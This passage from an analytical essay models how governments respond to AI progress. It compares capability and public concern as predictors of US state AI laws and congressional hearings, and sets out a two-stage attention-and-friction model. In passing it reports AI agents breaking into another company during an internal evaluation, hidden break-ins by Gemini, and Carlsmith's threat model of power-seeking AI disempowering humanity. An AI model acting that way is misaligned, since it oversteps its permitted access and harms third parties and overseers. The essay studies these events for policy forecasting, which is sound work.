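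Their friction simulations also produced the tall peak and fat tails, though less extreme than those of the real budgets. They attribute the difference partly to bandwagons, which the simulations left out.

The result for a single heavily weighted indicator matters for AI because the weights can change suddenly. Jones and Baumgartner give the example of Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where American officials had plenty of information about problems but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of abused prisoners appeared. ChatGPT may have similarly made politicians give much more weight to what existing models could do. If so, no single input is correct for all years, because capability, harm and use can each dominate at different times.

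A proper test on AI policy would need hundreds of policy changes, and four yearly totals are too few. Yearly counts of AI laws in 50 states over ten years might be enough, although many of those counts are zero.

### Which published forecasts include a response?

Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* multiplies the probabilities of six steps and arrives at about 5 per cent by 2070. It has no separate term for policy. Society's response is part of several steps, especially the fifth, in which AI systems seeking power go on to disempower nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith gives this step a probability of 40 per cent, which depends partly on whether people notice and correct earlier failures. If a forecaster expected a much better response and halved that probability, the total would fall to about 2.6 per cent. The input to the policy response is therefore closer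 to visible harm than to capability, but the report does not specify how much correction a given amount of harm would produce.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story rather than a set of equations, but it includes a political response. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo about a dangerous model that the leading company has kept for internal use. The public is outraged, and the government joins the company in an oversight committee. The story then splits depending on whether the committee slows development. The leak is the immediate trigger for the government's response, but capability also plays a part because officials have followed the technology for months.

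Takeoff models, which estimate how fast AI will improve as it approaches and passes human ability, mostly include a response from investment rather than policy. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide presentation, describes a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, has more economic impact, attracts more investment and so improves further. In Tom Davidson's takeoff model, investment speeds up at a "wake-up" point, when AI can automate 6 per cent of cognitive tasks. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, investment also responds to conditions inside the model.

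Both takeoff models thus treat society's reaction to capable AI as a reason for faster progress. This is partly realistic, since Google's first reaction to ChatGPT was to hurry. But in a forecast that includes an investment response and no policy response, public excitement can only make progress faster.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) comes closer to a policy response, with an argument from international competition. It contends that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence as they come to expect more harm from uncontrolled AI. Its input is the danger that governments perceive, which could rise because of a test result, an accident or a scientist's warning. The paper cites the institutions that governments built between 2023 and 2025 as a sign that fear of losing control drives state policy. That evidence is mixed, because the United States and Britain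 also refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025.

### A test with the available numbers

The best ECI score rose by 28.9 points between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Over the same period, the yearly number of congressional witnesses fell from 131 to 102 and the number of new state laws rose from 49 to 150. With capability level as the input, the slope b is about −1 witness per point and +3.5 laws per point, so the number of laws rose with capability but the number of witnesses did not. This comparison only tests the direction, because a straight line passes exactly through any two points.

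Adding 2022 reverses the result for witnesses. Epoch's scores for GPT-4 and later models don't include GPT-3.5, but its score can be roughly estimated from time horizons. GPT-4's time horizon was nine times as long as GPT-3.5's, a little over three doublings, and by Naam's rule of thumb each doubling is worth about five points. GPT-3.5 would then score about 110. With 18 witnesses in 2022, the best-fitting line through the three years has a slope of +1.5 witnesses per point instead of −1. The slope stays between 1.3 and 1.6 for any 2022 score from 100 to 120.

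One more year of data could change the slope again. The best score in 2026 was at least 167, but there is no witness count for that year yet. The slope would fall to about 0.4 if the count turns out to be 60 and rise to about 2.3 if it is 200. These two slopes would give very different predictions for 2027.

Capability gain is a poor predictor of the number of state laws. The best score rose by about 16 points in 2023, on the same rough estimate, then by 17 in 2024 and 12 in 2025, while the annual number of new laws tripled. If total strictness followed capability, the states would have passed a similar number of laws for each point gained. They passed about 3 laws per point in 2023, 8 in 2024 and more than 12 in 2025.

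The Pew Research Center's surveys allow a similar test of salience, using the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI. The state-law series allows a fairer comparison because it has a figure for 2024. The table shows two lines fitted only to the laws of 2023 and 2024, one based on capability and the other on the previous year's concern, along with the predictions from each for the next two years.

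| Year | Best ECI score | Concern in the previous year's survey | State laws | Predicted from capability | Predicted from concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 125.8 | 38% | 49 | used for the fit | used for the fit |
| 2024 | 142.7 | 52% | 131 | used for the fit | used for the fit |
| 2025 | 154.7 | 51% | 150 | 189 | 125 |
| 2026 | at least 167 | 50% | about 135 | at least 249 | 119 |

The figure of 135 for 2026 is an estimate, made by reducing the 2025 total in proportion to the fall in Brennen's half-year counts. A late burst of laws could raise the 2026 total, but only an enormous one would bring it to 249.

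Concern predicts both years much better than capability does. Its prediction for 2025 is 25 laws too low, and the four states that hold no regular session in even years passed 31 laws that year. Applying the same one-year delay to capability doesn't improve its predictions, which become even higher.

This is still weak evidence for salience. I chose the one-year delay knowing that the laws had jumped a year after concern did. Pew asks about worry rather than attention. Concern hardly moved after 2023, so the formula mostly predicts that 2025 and 2026 will look like 2024. Almost any input that jumped in 2023 and then stayed flat would predict this equally well, including the number of state legislators who had heard of ChatGPT.

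The data don't allow a similar test of novelty or harm. Testing novelty would require regular surveys of what people expect AI to be able to do. Testing harm would require a yearly measure with agreed weights for harms as different as a teenager's suicide and a break-in at a software company.

### Salience has to be forecast too

A forecaster who knew exactly how salience relates to policy would still have to predict salience. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay in 2021 on what AI would look like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about social effects were, overall, wrong even in direction, and that Kokotajlo has conceded this. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but Kokotajlo made his predictions in advance, while most explanations of ChatGPT's influence came after the fact.

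Harm has also been hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people widely expected AI to manipulate elections, but this has not happened on the scale they feared, and the effects of AI companions surprised most observers.

A two-stage model separates the problem into parts that a forecaster can study one at a time. The first stage turns events into attention:

A = dA₀ + pXN + qH

A₀ is last year's attention, and d is the share of it that remains. X is the share of people who can try the new system, N is how far it exceeds their expectations, and H is visible harm. The weights p and q set how strongly surprise and harm attract attention. Capability affects attention through N, because a better system is more likely to exceed expectations. It can also increase H by making accidents more serious.

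Suppose d is 0.5 and p and q are both 1. If attention starts at 1 and everyone can try a system that exceeds expectations by 6, attention rises to 6.5. If only a tenth of people can try the next system, which exceeds expectations by 5, attention falls to 3.75. If the following year brings another such system and an incident with a harm of 5, attention rises to about 7.4. This is roughly the pattern of ChatGPT, the reasoning models and the agent incidents. I chose the numbers to produce that pattern, so they illustrate the model but are not evidence for it.

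The model should have separate values of A for the public and for officials. A model that included only public attention would leave out the meeting with bank chiefs about Mythos Preview. For officials, X should include briefings from a company or a testing institute.

The second stage turns attention into policy. It can use the friction model, with attention as the signal S and a separate threshold F for each kind of response. In the example, suppose the threshold is 2 for a hearing and 5 for a federal law. Attention of 3.75 is enough for a hearing the same year. If attention stays at that level for a second year without an answer, the stored pressure reaches 7.5 and a law can pass.

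Research on other policy areas supports different thresholds for hearings and laws. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) reports that friction increases at later stages of the policy process in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, by True, Jones and Baumgartner, similarly links an institution's friction to how it converts the public's priorities into policy. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) argues that high friction produces long quiet periods interrupted by sharp changes, so it need not mean permanent gridlock.

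Differences between states show why the model should include institutions. California passed 62 AI laws from 2016 through 2025, while Missouri and Rhode Island passed none, according to Stanford HAI. Legislators in all three states could use the same chatbots and read the same national news, so differences in AI capability cannot explain the gap. California has many AI companies, and its legislature passes many laws on all kinds of subjects. A model of state policy could start from the number of laws each state usually passes.

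Party control can change the threshold, the kind of policy or both. The study *Measuring the stasis* argues that polarisation in Congress has made the quiet periods longer and the bursts of change rarer, which would mean that F is higher for federal laws than it used to be. Party control also helped determine how presidents responded to similar amounts of attention. Biden required reports from developers, while Trump asked them to volunteer. But Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047, so the model should not assume that one party regulates AI and the other does not.

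The same news can also lead to opposite policies. A visibly stronger AI system makes people more afraid of an accident and more afraid that a rival country will get ahead. DeepSeek's R1 mostly produced the second fear. Attention predicts only the size of the policy response, so a forecaster needs something else to predict its direction.

### How often will attention jump?

One way to forecast attention is to estimate how often large jumps occur, without predicting their causes. Political attention to AI jumped roughly twice in the four years after ChatGPT's launch, in 2023 and 2026, which is a rate of 0.5 jumps a year. If such jumps occurred at random, the chance of at least one in a given year would be 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent.

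Two periods are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from about 0.06 to 1.8 a year, or an annual chance of 6 to 84 per cent. The rate may also be rising as agents take on more work. The estimate treats the Mythos announcement, the Hugging Face attack and the warnings from Anthropic's staff as one period, and counting them separately would double the rate.

This uncertainty matters more for a forecast of next year than for one of the next decade. A single accident in March could decide whether Congress holds hearings in April. Over ten years, some accidents and surprising products are very likely, and an estimate based on how capable and widespread AI will be might predict the average policy response reasonably well. Long forecasts, such as Barnett's for 2035, still have to allow for laws that governments later weaken or repeal, as Colorado did with its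 law on algorithmic discrimination.

### A powerful model used only inside a company

Suppose a company trains a model that is a year ahead of anything on the market, uses it only for its own research, and doesn't announce it. At the average pace of 2024 and 2025, a one-year lead would be about 14 ECI points.

The candidate inputs now predict different responses. A formula based on capability predicts a stronger response, because C has gone up. Salience and novelty predict none, because people outside the company have not seen the model. Everyday use also predicts none, unless the company's own researchers count as users. In the friction model, no pressure builds up, because no signal reaches the government. Jones and Baumgartner's account includes "cognitive costs", which arise when people do not know they have a decision to make.

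*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends basing safety and security policies on demonstrated capabilities, and labour policies on observable economic effects. On this view, a model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern "when it exists, not when it is commercially available". AI companies' own thresholds work this way. But the recommendation doesn't show that governments will respond to capability, and they cannot respond to a model they do not know about.

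The Hugging Face attack came close to this case. It happened during one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, so nobody had to buy or use a product for the harm to occur. Congress learned of the danger because the agents broke into another company. In the two-stage model, H was nonzero even though X was zero. The attack also makes it hard to argue that risks arise only at deployment, unless an internal test counts as deployment.

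Some harm stays hidden for months, as Gemini's break-ins did in 2026, and cannot affect public attention until it becomes public. A forecaster should therefore multiply harm by the chance that it becomes known. Each incident has either its full effect on attention or none, so if half of them come to light, the average effect is half what it would be if all did.

Disclosure rules would raise the chance that an internal AI model draws official attention. Under the rule in Trahan's planned version of the FRONTIER Act, this could happen without a leak or an accident. The model of the policy response would then contain a feedback loop, because a law passed after one incident would make governments more likely to notice the next danger.

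Without disclosure, the policy response depends heavily on employees. *AI 2027* relies on a whistleblower, and in 2026 Jacob Coxon's public resignation did more to get Congress's attention than most technical reports. A company with loyal staff and good security could keep a dangerous model secret for longer than a careless company could, so the timing of a political response is a poor guide to when the danger began.

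### Too few events for so many causes

The two-stage model has more parameters than the available data can test. The first stage needs values for d, p and q. The second needs at least one weight and two thresholds, and more if it accounts for party control or differences between public and official attention. The yearly data cover only four or five years, and some of those years lack a witness count or a comparable count of laws. A forecaster would have to choose many of the values by judgement and then show how much the forecast changes when those values change.

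The causes also tend to occur close together. In 2026 an attack, a resignation, a chief executive's essay and an election all happened within four months. Yearly totals can't separate their effects, just as they can't separate the effects of ChatGPT from those of GPT-4.

Attention also does not have to produce strict rules. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites 2023 polling in which about 60 per cent of respondents supported a six-month pause in AI development, but no government ordered one. The paper cautions that greater concern does not necessarily lead to a matching change in policy. The September 2026 accord is another example, because it is voluntary.

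Risk forecasts usually need an estimate of how strict policy is rather than a count of laws. A forecaster could score each measure by whether it is binding, which developers it covers and whether it lets a government stop a release. Biden's 2023 order would score higher than Trump's voluntary testing order, while the export-control letter that took Fable 5 offline would score high, but only for 18 days. Scoring would involve judgement, so several people should score each measure independently, ideally without knowing which event it followed.
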